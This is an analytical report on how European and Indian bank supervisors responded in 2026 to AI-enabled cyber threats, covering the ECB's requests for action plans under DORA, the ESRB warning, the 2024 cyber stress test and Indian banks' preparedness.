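The request about minor flaws follows from the model's ability to combine them. Suppose a bank's network has 20 minor flaws, none dangerous alone. An attacker who can chain two, three or four flaws has 6,175 combinations to consider (190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four). Almost all will be useless, but a model can work through far more of them than a human team can. If the bank fixes half of the flaws, the number of combinations falls by 94%, to 375 (45 + 120 + 210). Fixing minor flaws is therefore much more useful than their individual ratings would suggest.

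But a bank cannot treat every flaw as urgent, and Elderson also said that banks' measures should be "risk-based", which normally means dealing with the greatest risks first. He did not explain how to reconcile the two instructions. A bank could reasonably read him as asking for much shorter deadlines for minor flaws, while still putting the most important systems first.

His advice to use existing AI tools has some support from the case of curl, open-source software that programs use to transfer data. Mythos found only one previously unknown vulnerability in curl, after its developers had spent months searching its 170,000 lines of code with other AI tools and had fixed more than 200 bugs. This seems to show that access to the latest models isn't crucial, since the developers did most of the work without Mythos, though CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks* uses the story to argue that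 it is. Curl is an easy case, however, because its developers know their code well and can change it themselves, whereas a bank runs far more software and has bought much of it from other companies.

Elderson said in June that more than 85% of the banks under European supervision already used AI. The figure covers all kinds of AI, so it does not show how many banks were using AI to look for flaws in their own software.

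Elderson's four requests were not binding. Earlier in the May interview he had explained, on another subject, that binding obligations come from EU regulations, or from EU directives once countries have put them into national law. Even the ECB's formal guides contain only non-binding expectations, and a newsletter interview has less authority than a guide. Banks did have binding duties under DORA, though, and their supervisory teams could ask what they had done about Elderson's advice.

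Some reporting made the ECB's position sound firmer. *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*, an undated story in The Next Web that probably appeared in the second half of May, describes a formal follow-up statement. According to the story, banks had to assume attackers would have AI tools as capable as Mythos, and had until the end of 2026 to demonstrate their readiness. The first claim is a fair reading of Elderson, who told the Financial Times that malicious actors might soon have the technology. But the deadline does not appear in his interview, his June speech or Buch's interview, so it is best left out of any account of what the ECB required.

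### The online meeting of 26 May

Six weeks after the first questions, the ECB held a large meeting on the subject, which Elderson had announced through the Financial Times. According to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*, he wanted the ECB to warn banks about Mythos and similar models, press them to install patches faster, and encourage American banks with access to share their findings with European ones. He said the cybersecurity problems the ECB had been raising for years were "all still valid" but that banks now had to deal with them faster.

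The meeting was much broader than the word "summons" suggests, according to a person familiar with the agenda quoted in an AFP report carried by The Star. The report mentions more than 300 participants from industry, the public sector and representative associations. They were to share experiences and discuss common problems, and the exchanges would continue afterwards.

The same source said the meeting was meant to support "the preparation of action plans". The ECB did ask for such plans on 7 July, when it gave banks four months to draw them up, as Canepa reported in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. Elderson was vaguer in public, saying on 3 June that the ECB had brought banks together to discuss what the new models meant for their resilience and what practical action they should take.

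De Guindos told reporters on 27 May that an American bank with access to Mythos had given a presentation, according to Reuters, but he did not name the bank. This was probably the closest most of the European banks present had come to first-hand evidence about the model. It also followed Elderson's advice of 13 May to learn from banks that had access. It is unclear how much the European banks learned, because a bank has good reasons not to describe its own unrepaired weaknesses to 300 people.

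### The "price of admission"

Elderson made his fullest argument on 3 June in Zurich, at a Goldman Sachs conference on European finance. He opened with the 2023 ransomware attack on the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The bank had plenty of capital but could not operate normally, and the attack disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds. The bank used manual workarounds to meet its obligations, and reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick.

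Elderson thinks major banks have avoided worse harm partly because they are hard to attack. Years of work on defence raised what he calls the "price of admission", and many attackers turned to less prepared sectors. He expects AI to lower that price, possibly by orders of magnitude.

Cheaper attacks can make even a bank with good defences worth attacking. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack would bring criminals €2 million and has a 10% chance of working, so the expected gain is €200,000. If the attack costs €300,000 to prepare, they will look elsewhere. If AI cuts the cost to €30,000, the attack becomes worthwhile, although the bank's defences are as good as before. To make it unprofitable again, the bank would have to reduce the chance of success from 10% to below 1.5%. This reasoning applies to criminals who want money. A hostile state that wants to cause disruption may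 not care about the cost, and high costs probably did less to deter it even before AI.

Elderson concluded that this was a problem for banks' boards, not only their security departments. He wanted boards to take charge of it and to spend on people, systems and governance over several years, while profits were high. The ECB would write to the chief executives of all the banks and follow up with individual banks. Since 2023, supervisors had rehearsed their own response to large cyber incidents, including attacks that also disable the computer systems of the ECB and national authorities.

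A day earlier, Buch had given the French newspaper Les Echos an interview, which the ECB published on 10 June. In *Interview with Les Echos*, Buch (2026) said that cyber threats could be systemic if attackers hit a provider that several banks relied on. Her examples of the ECB's work were mostly existing activities: monitoring how banks outsource their technology, following up earlier findings and helping banks share knowledge. The economist Ignazio Angeloni wanted supervisors to go further. In *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, Angeloni (2026) argued on 5 June that they had to treat AI both as a systemic risk and as a tool for strengthening banks' defences.

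Lagarde returned to the subject on 17 June at a symposium in Venice on work in the age of AI, according to *ECB*, a report in Il Sole 24 Ore. She said financial crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had, and that the ECB's task was to keep AI from causing one. She called for global governance of AI modelled on the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. She repeated that the ECB would write to chief executives, who had to understand that resilience would require serious investment. She mentioned a test of 109 banks as evidence of work already done.

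### The 2024 stress test

The ECB's test of those 109 banks ran from January to July 2024, almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the ECB (2024) did not mention AI in its press release. The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) nevertheless states that the ECB had subjected the banks to a "severe AI-powered cyberattack scenario". In a Chinese-language report of Lagarde's speech, 信報財經新聞's *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險*, she refers simply to a major cyberattack scenario and immediately afterwards says that the coming letters would help banks prepare for AI attacks. The Next Web may have merged the two statements.

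In the fictitious scenario, all preventive measures failed and the attacker severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Supervisors assumed the break-in had succeeded because they wanted to know how banks would respond and recover.

The ECB included 109 of the 113 banks it directly supervised at the time, leaving out the others for reasons such as restructuring. All 109 answered a questionnaire and sent in documents. The ECB also chose 28 of them, with different business models and in different countries, to actually recover their computer systems and prove that the recovery had worked. Supervisors visited these banks on site. The other 81 provided only written answers and documents.

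Banks first had to show they could respond by activating their crisis plans, informing customers, suppliers and the police, working out which services the attack would affect, and finding workarounds to keep operating. Then they had to show they could recover by restoring data from backups, coordinating with essential suppliers, getting the affected systems running again, and learning from the experience.

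The ECB found that banks had the necessary plans but needed to improve them. According to The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024), its recommendations mainly concerned keeping the business going after an attack, making better backups and looking more closely at outside providers. The ECB also wanted banks to meet their own recovery targets and to estimate properly what an attack would cost them. It gave each bank feedback and used the results in its annual review of banks' risks, but not to set their capital levels. The European Banking Federation, the banks' main lobby group, accepted the findings, and its *Stress test reaffirms the need for close cooperation between banks and supervisors* (2024) says that the exercise produced valuable lessons.

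Elderson said that by June 2026 banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings. That fits Lagarde's statement that they had fixed most of the weaknesses, but more than a quarter of the findings remained after 22 months. Elderson did not say what these were or how they were distributed among banks. Every bank might have had a few minor findings left to address, or most banks might have finished while a handful had fixed very little. The second would be more worrying, because the weakest banks would have the most left to do.

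The test is still useful evidence on recovery, because a bank with ruined databases has to restore them in the same way whether a person or an AI model broke in. But it provides almost no evidence on how quickly banks find and patch vulnerabilities, which Elderson most wanted them to change. It also assessed each bank's recovery separately. The IMF most feared simultaneous failures, and a supplier that can help one bank restore its systems over a weekend might be unable to help 30 banks at once.

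Les Echos asked Buch whether the arrival of Mythos called for a new test. She replied that one was "not currently on the agenda", and that the priorities were adequate protection and shared knowledge. The ECB's calendar may partly explain this. The ECB takes part in an EU-wide stress test every second year and chooses a special topic for the years in between. It chose cyber resilience in 2024, and in 2026 it was running a different exercise, which Buch linked to geopolitical and credit risks.

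There is also a practical case for waiting. The 2024 test took about half a year, and another would have occupied some of the specialists banks needed for patching. DORA also provides for tests on individual institutions in which specialists imitate real attackers. These can show whether a bank notices an intruder as well as whether it recovers. But without a new common test, the ECB had no up-to-date way to compare all its banks under the same conditions.

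### Were euro area banks ready?

On 20 April, Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said the threat did not cause "panic or alarm bells ringing on our side", according to Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026). Speaking as head of the Association of German Banks, he added that banks had to take the threat into account in their daily risk management. He thought Germany's banks were well prepared, but his association had set up a working group to inform and guide banks, particularly smaller ones.

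According to CPO Magazine, de Guindos said the reverse five weeks later, declaring banks broadly unready for the risk from models like Mythos at the end of what the magazine calls a weeks-long inspection. The remarks Reuters quoted are milder. He said that "we have to invest more", that this applied to small banks as well as large ones, and that everyone had to understand the new models much better. One can infer from these remarks that he thought banks were not ready, but he does not say so in them. "Inspection" is also too strong a word for the questioning that Reuters described.

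Elderson's Zurich speech is a better guide to the ECB's view, because the full text is public. He ranked financial services among the sectors best prepared for cyberattacks, but said that "some banks' preparedness is still weak". Buch likewise said that banks generally had response and recovery plans but needed to strengthen them. Most of what Sewing said is compatible with this, because he was describing German banks as a group, while the ECB was most concerned about the weaker banks across the euro area.

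Both sides also had reasons for their tone. A banking association does not want to frighten depositors, and a supervisor who wants banks to spend more has little reason to praise them. Neither published a measurement that would settle the matter, such as how long banks took to patch their critical systems. Elderson cited a global survey from February in which 86% of banks' chief risk officers called cybersecurity a top priority for the next 12 months, while 62% said the same of credit risk. The survey shows that risk officers were paying attention to cybersecurity before Mythos appeared, but not that their banks' defences were adequate.

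Bank-Verlag's *Managing Cyber Risks in the Era of Powerful AI Models* (2026) summarises the priorities that banks of different sizes described at a webinar for German banks on 24 June, which Sewing's association helped to organise. A large bank would typically set up a steering board and a task force, scan its software with AI, reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach and demand better security from its suppliers. A smaller bank's priorities include making sure that technical staff can see which vulnerabilities exist and putting one person in charge of following up repairs. These are basic steps, which suggests that at least some smaller banks had not yet taken them.

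BaFin, the German financial supervisor, took a position between Sewing's calm and Elderson's urgency. It told the webinar that full compliance with DORA and good routine security were a solid foundation but no longer enough. It said banks also had to assess and fix a growing number of vulnerabilities quickly, starting with their critical systems. This sets clearer priorities than Elderson's instruction to fix minor flaws right away.

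The webinar's other advice to banks included specifying exact versions of the open-source components they use, instead of automatically taking the latest ones, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into new releases. This can make faster patching harder, because somebody then has to approve every update, including urgent patches.

BaFin also raised the problem of old systems that some banks still run but nobody can patch any more, often because the maker has stopped supporting them. Faster patching does not help with these systems, so BaFin wanted banks to have a separate strategy for them. In the short term, a bank can cut them off from the rest of its network so that an intruder who gets into one cannot go further, but replacing them takes much longer.

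## The ECB's demand for action plans and its basis in EU law

On 7 July 2026 the ECB sent the letter that Elderson and Lagarde had announced in June. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asked the chief executive of every significant institution to submit, by 31 October, a plan for strengthening the bank's defences. Buch based the letter on DORA, which had applied to the banks since January 2025, and it created no new legal duties. To enforce the request, the ECB would have to rely on DORA and its own general supervisory powers.

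The letter also covered the European units of four American banks, JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to Pape (2026) in *ECB tells banks*. Only the plans were due by 31 October, and each bank was to set its own dates for fixing its gaps. The headline on Pape's story wrongly gave 31 October as the deadline for the fixes.

### What Buch asked for

Buch described the same problem as Elderson but did not name Mythos. She called the change a long-term shift not tied to any single tool. This was sensible, because a plan written against one model would soon have been out of date. She also wrote that AI made existing risks faster and larger without adding entirely new ones. If so, existing law already covers them, and the ECB did not have to wait for new legislation.

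Each plan had to contain concrete measures, the money and staff for them, the people responsible and the dates. Banks had to cover six areas, which Buch set out in an annex:

| Area | Timing | Examples of suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | Short term | List all technology, including bought and open-source components. Reduce the number of systems that face the internet and monitor the rest |
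| Patching | Short term | Scan the most important systems first. Prepare staff for more frequent and larger batches of patches |
| Detection | Short term | Watch access logs and network traffic for signs of a break-in |
| Governance, training and suppliers | Short term | Check that budgets and staffing are sufficient. Find out whether suppliers are ready to patch faster |
| Layered defences and modernisation | Structural | Divide the network into separate parts. Replace systems that their makers no longer support |
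| Recovery and information sharing | Structural | Rehearse fast, large-scale attacks and cloud outages. Exchange information about threats with other banks |

The structural measures are based on the assumption that an attacker will get in, so Buch recommended zero trust, a security design that continually checks every user, device and program instead of trusting those inside the network. She wanted banks to add other controls around old systems they can't replace.

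In May, Elderson had told banks to fix minor flaws right away but also to base their measures on risk, without explaining how to do both. Buch said they should start with internet-facing systems, then move on to cloud services and their own data centres, with particular attention to critical systems and the security tools themselves. She also wanted banks to keep their systems stable while patching faster.

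The specific actions in each area were only "for consideration". Buch did not set a maximum number of days for installing a patch or a minimum budget. A uniform rule would have suited some of the 111 banks badly, but without one a bank can promise "faster patching" without committing to a deadline. The effect of the demand therefore depended largely on how closely supervisors read the plans.

Buch also went beyond computer security, writing that banks could consider whether their wider limits on risk, including their policies for granting loans, still reflected the threat. She did not elaborate, but a borrower that a cyberattack could shut down for a month may be a worse credit risk than it appears from its accounts.

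### Time to do the work

The ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 because the specialists who answer supervisors' questions also patch banks' systems. It also offered to consider changes to inspections and other reviews case by case, and some banks might get more time to deal with earlier findings outside the six areas.

Buch told banks to deal with findings in those areas without delay, including any left over from the 2024 stress test. For example, a bank could ask for more time to finish an overdue report on an unrelated technology matter, but not to repair its backup system.

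By postponing the questionnaire, the ECB gave up a comparable set of answers in the autumn of 2026, when it was about to start comparing the banks' action plans. Every bank answers the same questions in a questionnaire, but each bank wrote its own action plan.

### What DORA already required

DORA is an EU regulation, so it binds banks directly. Most of what Buch asked for corresponds to provisions in DORA, whose full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

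| Duty | DORA articles | What the ECB's letter added |
|---|---|---|
| Board responsibility | 5 | A check that budgets, staff and tools are enough for faster patching |
| Risk management | 6 to 16 | One dated plan that starts with the most exposed systems |
| Incident reporting | 17 to 23 | No new reporting duty |
| Testing | 24 to 27 | Exercises built around fast, large-scale attacks |
| Suppliers | 28 to 30 | A check that suppliers are ready for faster disclosure and patching |

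Under Article 5, a bank's board bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk and can't hand it off to a head of security. The board must approve the bank's resilience strategy, provide a suitable budget and review that budget periodically. Board members must also keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training.

Articles 6 to 9 govern the daily work. A bank must keep inventories of its technology, map the critical parts and the links between them, and look for vulnerabilities continually. It must assess the risks of its old systems at least once a year. Article 9 requires documented policies for patches, but also requires the bank to test, approve and record changes before they go live. The bank is therefore legally required both to patch and to do so carefully.

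When a major incident occurs, a bank must send its supervisor an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report on the cause. A significant institution sends these to its national authority, which must pass them to the ECB immediately. Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as the number of customers affected, the length of the outage and the data lost. A bank that finds a dangerous vulnerability and fixes it before anyone exploits it has no incident to report. The action plans could therefore give the ECB information that incident reports do not.

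Under the testing rules, banks must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Banks that the authorities select must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, normally every three years. That is a long gap given how fast AI is advancing. The exercises Buch suggested, with many simultaneous break-ins, would go beyond these minimum requirements.

A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* describes the letter as a demand that banks' arrangements work in practice as well as on paper. That description fits, because DORA already required banks to manage technology risk, and the ECB now wanted to see, by a fixed date, what each bank would do about AI-enabled attacks, a fast-growing part of that risk.

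### How binding was the letter?

In a letter sent to all the banks at once, Buch called on them to act and set out what the ECB expected. Pape's story called the letter an order, and EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026) called it a directive, but legally it was neither. A directive is EU legislation, and to bind a bank, the ECB adopts a formal decision, gives reasons and normally hears the bank first.

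A bank would still have found it hard to refuse. Article 6 of DORA requires banks to give their supervisor complete and up-to-date information on technology risk when asked. The ECB could also have turned the request into a formal decision for any bank that sent nothing.

DORA does not mention action plans against AI, so a thin plan is not a breach in itself. But it may lead supervisors to an actual breach, such as an incomplete inventory or a patching policy that nobody follows. A bank therefore has more to fear from weak controls, like an unpatched login page, than from an unimpressive plan.

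The joint supervisory team would normally start by discussing the weaknesses with the bank and setting dates for correcting them. It can also send inspectors and take the weaknesses into account in the ECB's annual review, in which supervisors score each bank's risks. If that isn't enough, Article 16 of Council Regulation 1024/2013, the regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor, lets the ECB require a bank to improve its controls, hold more capital or restrict risky activities. The ECB can use these powers if the bank has broken the rules or is likely to do so within 12 months, or if its arrangements don't ensure that it manages its risks soundly. It therefore doesn't always have to prove a breach of DORA.

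A bank that disobeys a formal ECB decision can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, for at most six months. For a bank with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, that is up to €500,000 a day. In principle the ECB can also fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking directly applicable EU law.

Each member state also sets its own penalties for breaches of DORA. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, found that most countries combine a limit based on turnover with a fixed amount. The turnover limits range from 5% in Spain to 10% in Sweden, and the fixed amounts from €2 million in the Czech Republic to €20 million in Italy. Subject to national law, authorities can also penalise board members and other individuals responsible for a breach, which may give executives a stronger reason to read the action plan carefully than a fine on the bank would.

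### Suppliers the ECB does not supervise

The ECB can't inspect a cloud company the way it inspects a bank, yet the company's failure could stop many banks at once. According to EconoTimes, the ECB said in December that about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro area banks involved outside providers. Many of those providers are based outside the EU.

One of the two ways DORA affects suppliers is through their contracts with banks. A bank remains fully responsible when it buys a service from someone else, and Article 30 lists what the contract must contain, such as service levels, help during incidents and, for critical functions, rights to inspect. The law firm Linklaters connects these clauses with the ECB's request that banks review how their suppliers handle changes. For example, a bank can't guarantee that an urgent patch will be installed within two days if its contract gives the supplier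 ten days to do it.

The other way is direct oversight of critical suppliers. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), three EU bodies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, decide which suppliers are critical. One of the three then becomes the lead overseer of each supplier and can demand documents, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of its designation, or banks may not use it.

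The lead overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, but only for refusing information or obstructing an inspection. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million in total.

The overseer cannot fine a supplier for ignoring a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will comply or explain why not, and if it does neither properly, the overseer makes that public. Banking supervisors can then warn the banks that use the service and, as a last resort, require a bank to suspend the service or end the contract. This would be drastic with a large cloud provider, because the bank might be unable to move its systems elsewhere quickly, and the suspension could cause the outage supervisors wanted to avoid.

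The volunteers who maintain much open-source software usually have no contract with the bank and are not critical suppliers under DORA, so neither route applies to them. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities in the products they sell, but it does not apply in full until December 2027. Until then, a bank that depends on an abandoned open-source component has to repair it, replace it or shield it from the internet.

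### Following one measure from the letter to the check

Faster patching of internet-facing systems is a good test of the arrangement, because attackers can reach these systems directly and the results are easy to count. Under DORA, Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 already requires banks to scan the systems behind critical functions at least weekly and to set deadlines for installing patches, but each bank decides how long those deadlines are.

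Suppose a bank has 400 internet-facing systems and allows itself 14 days to install an urgent patch on them. Its board decides this is too slow. In the action plan, the bank promises that from 31 March 2027 it will install urgent patches within two days. It budgets €3 million, hires six engineers, makes its head of infrastructure responsible and reports the results to the board every month. A supplier runs 60 of the systems under a contract that allows ten days, so the plan must also include a date for renegotiating the contract and a temporary way to shield those systems.

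A supervisor reading this plan can ask how the bank knows that it has 400 systems. If an external scan finds 420, the 20 that the bank missed have no owner and probably no patches. The supervisor can also ask who may approve an emergency change on a Sunday, and what happens when a patch breaks something.

After three months the bank reports that it installed 190 of 200 urgent patches (95%) within two days and the other ten in 40 days each. The 190 patches left systems exposed for at most 380 days in total (190 × 2), and the ten late ones left them exposed for 400 days (10 × 40). So 5% of the patches caused more than half of the exposure. The total of at most 780 days is still far below the 2,800 days that the old 14-day deadline allowed (200 × 14), so the bank has made real progress. But its supervisors should spend most of their time on the ten late patches, because a single old server that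 staff are afraid to restart may explain all of them.

They also need the number of outages that patching caused, in case the bank met its deadline by cutting its tests. They should look at the patch records as well as the summary the board receives.

Buch encouraged boards to set limits of this kind. A board that has approved a two-day limit will find it harder to overlook a 40-day delay. In the annex, she asked banks to review their risk appetite frameworks, which set out how much risk a board accepts, and to add measures and thresholds for more frequent patching.

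### The Systemic Risk Board's warning

On the same day as the ECB's letter, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which Lagarde chairs, published a warning about AI-driven attacks. It had adopted the warning on 25 June, but the text already mentions the ECB's request and its 31 October deadline, so the two institutions evidently coordinated. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

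The ESRB argued in its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) that AI widens three gaps, which it called asymmetries.

The first gap is between countries, because most leading AI companies are outside the EU and European institutions depend on foreign firms and governments for access to the models. The ESRB wanted the EU and its member states to have timely access, and the European Commission promised guidance on this by the end of the year. The ESRB also warned that giving access to only some member states or types of institution could split the EU's single financial market.

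AI also widens the gap between attackers and defenders, as Elderson had argued in Zurich, because it makes attacks cheaper while defenders still have to test changes and wait for patches. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a longer note behind the warning, acknowledges that regulation contributes to this gap, because the rules on testing and approving changes keep systems stable but may slow defensive measures.

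The third gap is between richer and poorer institutions. Security software and specialist staff cost a small bank almost as much as a large one. A minimum of €5 million a year, for example, would be 0.05% of revenue for a bank that takes in €10 billion and 5% for one that takes in €100 million. The ESRB suggested that smaller institutions could share some of these costs through existing industry initiatives. If they don't, an attack on a weak bank could spread to stronger ones through the links between them.

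Many of these weaker institutions did not receive the ECB's letter, which went only to significant institutions. A&O Shearman expected national supervisors, including Germany's BaFin, to make similar demands of smaller banks.

An ESRB warning is not binding. ESRB recommendations carry more weight, because the authorities that receive them must act or explain why they have not. The board also relied heavily on judgement. It expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short to medium term but did not quantify this, and it conceded in the note that there was little data on how the models perform outside tests. A&O Shearman pointed out that the ESAs' first annual report on major incidents under DORA, published in June, had found relatively few cybersecurity incidents. The warning was a forecast rather than a description of damage already done, though a risk can be severe before it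 causes many incidents.

### The European Supervisory Authorities' reply

The ESAs (2026) also replied on 7 July, supporting the warning, urging financial firms to adapt their security and announcing that they were talking to critical suppliers about their preparations. They called DORA and the EU's AI Act a solid foundation, but the ESRB had written that no fully effective framework yet existed for a lasting increase in systemic cyber risk. The two views are compatible because DORA is mostly about making each firm resilient, whereas the ESRB was worried about many firms failing together, which no single bank's action plan can prevent.

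The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), issued on 31 July, went into more detail. The statement covers the whole financial sector, including the insurers and investment firms that the ECB's letter did not reach. It groups possible measures under prevention, detection and management, and gives examples in an annex. The ESAs stressed that the annex created no additional requirements and that firms should take account of their size and risks.

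Some of the ESAs' examples are more specific than the ECB's. The ESAs suggested patching high-risk systems automatically and, over time, doing the same for all others, including backup and disaster recovery systems. Banks can easily neglect these because customers never see them, but an attacker who destroys the main system and exploits the same flaw in the backup leaves the bank with nothing to restore. Because automation can spread a faulty patch quickly, the ESAs wanted clear rules on which patches to automate, automated tests and a way to reverse each change.

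They also advised firms to keep their source code and critical settings confidential, because AI can search leaked code for flaws. This helps with software a bank wrote itself but does little for open-source components, whose code is already public.

The ESAs had already asked critical providers how they were managing the new risks. They used the answers to set priorities for 2027, when they expect to examine how well prepared these companies are for AI-driven attacks. A bank that submitted its action plan in October would therefore have to rely on its own enquiries about its providers for some time.

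### What had happened by December 2026

The ECB was also working on the problem internationally. In her letter, Buch mentioned the G7 group of large advanced economies, the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banks, and the Financial Stability Board. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* reports that the Financial Stability Board had said in June that powerful AI models might sharply increase cyber risks and that patching was important. These forums can align supervisors' expectations across countries, which helps international banks, but they can't impose duties on a bank.

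The action plans were due on 31 October. Nine days later, Buch discussed the state of the banking sector with the euro area's finance ministers. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for that meeting, describes AI as both a source of competitiveness for banks and a potential risk to financial stability.

On 19 November the ECB (2026) announced the results of its annual review of banks. It kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 and focused its priorities on financial and operational resilience. A day later, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported on Risk.net that the review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores.

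These figures are worse than Elderson suggested in June, when he said that "some" banks were still weakly prepared. They don't show how serious the deficiencies were, though, and a bank with one outdated policy may count the same as a bank with dozens of unpatched servers. They also come from the annual review, not the action plans, so they provide little information about what banks did after July. The ECB evidently did not respond with a general increase in capital requirements, which would help banks absorb losses from an attack but would not restore their computers.

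On 7 December Buch said the ECB was still assessing the action plans and would share its findings with the banks, according to EconoTimes. Seyfferth (2026) reported the same day in *EZB prüft Banken-Pläne gegen Cyberangriffe mit KI*, on the German trade site Dr. Web, that the evaluation was under way. The EconoTimes story does not give the number of banks that met the deadline or the number whose plans fell short.

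The comparison across banks is therefore not public. It may never be published in full, because Buch promised in July to share the conclusions with the banks and did not mention publication. Keeping some of it confidential makes sense, since a list of common weaknesses would help attackers. But the ECB could publish aggregate figures that don't identify any bank, such as the median time banks take to patch an internet-facing system.

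On 4 December EconoTimes reported that HSBC would set aside non-mandatory system changes because of security warnings linked to AI and to new threats to encryption. HSBC is a British group, and the report does not attribute the decision to the ECB. Postponing other work in this way can free staff and testing time for faster patching without new hiring. Buch had asked boards to check whether they had enough staff and testing time, and a bank that postpones other projects has probably found that it does not.

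## Were Indian banks' defences inadequate?

Indian officials, like those at the ECB, told banks in the spring of 2026 to strengthen their defences, but none is on record as calling those defences inadequate. The evidence suggests India's large banks had sound routine security but had only partly prepared for AI-driven attacks. There is much less evidence about small co-operative banks, which the RBI left out of its survey and which often depend on shared suppliers.

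### What ministers and officials said

On 23 April, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the heads of India's commercial banks. According to the Lokmat Times, senior officials from the RBI and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's shared retail payment systems, also attended, as did Sanjay Bahl, who heads the government's computer emergency response team, CERT-In.

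Sitharaman called the threat from the latest AI model unprecedented. According to News On AIR, she told banks to hire the best security specialists and to report anything suspicious to CERT-In immediately. She asked the Indian Banks' Association, the industry's main body, to set up a way for banks to respond jointly. She also wanted banks and government agencies to share threat information in real time.

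The finance ministry credited banks with progress on security, and officials described existing systems as secure for now, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In*. Sitharaman came closest to criticism after the meeting, when she opened a State Bank of India office in Pune. "We need something new, something far more versatile", she said, according to Outlook Business' *Sitharaman Flags Mythos AI Cyber Threat, Directs Banks to Boost Defences*. She was talking about future threats, so the remark implies that current defences would not be enough for long.

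M. Nagaraju, the top civil servant in the finance ministry's department for banks, spoke at an Indian Banks' Association event on 7 May, the day of the IMF's warning. "I hope the banking community is prepared well in case Mythos is released publicly", he said, as reported by Kelkar (2026) in *Here’s what DFS Secretary Nagaraju says about banks’ preparedness for emerging AI risks*. He was expressing doubt and did not cite an inspection or a test. He was concerned because banks are closely connected to each other and to payment systems and markets, and because they depend on old computer systems. He asked them to keep testing their resilience and to rehearse their plans for staying open during an attack.

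### What bankers said

Bankers who spoke under their own names sounded confident. In Mint's *Why HDFC Bank, Axis Bank and others are ramping up AI cyber defences*, Ramesh Lakshminarayanan, chief information officer of HDFC Bank, India's largest private lender, said the bank was hiring specialists in AI security and in simulated attacks. Vinay Tiwari, head of security at Axis Bank, described similar exercises and training in AI-driven threat detection. Neither gave results, such as how quickly their staff caught the simulated attackers.

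An unnamed senior banker told Mint that most banks' cyber insurance does not cover AI-related incidents. Jayant Saran of the consultancy Deloitte said that almost none of India's biggest banks had engineers with the skills needed to deal with current AI threats, and that there were too few such engineers to hire.

Security chiefs who spoke anonymously were franker about their own banks. *Cybersecurity in the Age of AI*, a May 2026 report by the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, quoted several of them. One, at a mid-sized private bank, said that changing and patching systems still took one to three months, while attacks could take days or hours.

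Another, at a state-owned bank, described the volume of work. A large cloud company had announced 169 vulnerabilities at once. If 50 of them affected the bank, each on 5,000 machines, it would have 250,000 fixes to make. That overstates the work, because a bank can test one patch and install it automatically on thousands of machines. But automatic installation can miss some machines, and an attacker needs only one of them.

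The security chief of a life insurer told BCG that the threat from the newest models was "a lot of hype at the moment", because no organisation seemed to have suffered from it yet. By August the Indian Banks' Association was closer to the officials' view, writing in a foreword to its *Frontier AI Unleashed* (2026) that institutions "must enhance preparedness".

### The RBI's survey of 43 institutions

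On 30 June the Reserve Bank of India published a survey of cyber preparedness in its half-yearly Financial Stability Report. The survey covered 33 commercial banks and ten finance companies from the top tier of the Reserve Bank's supervision, but no co-operative banks, which belong to their members and are often small and local.

The RBI found that these institutions were good at looking for vulnerabilities in their most important systems, including through simulated break-ins. They had also become better at reporting serious incidents to regulators and their own boards. They reported very little disruption to critical customer services in the financial year to March 2026 and contained most incidents within 24 hours.

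The RBI identified two general weaknesses, staff training and forensic preparedness. Training matters because attackers often get in by deceiving an employee. Forensic preparedness is the ability to preserve digital evidence after a break-in. Without that evidence, a bank may not be able to work out which flaw the attacker used or whether the attacker is still inside.

Preparation for AI-driven attacks was incomplete. Most institutions placed themselves at a "developing" or "intermediate" stage, and a smaller share called themselves "mature". They also ranked AI-enabled attacks as the greatest cyber risk of the next 12 months. Telangana Today's *AI-enabled cyber attacks biggest near-term challenge for banks, says RBI* (2026) attributes this ranking to the RBI, but the RBI was reporting the institutions' answers. In its own, milder comment, the RBI called AI-enabled threats an evolving risk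 and expected banks to keep building on their existing controls.

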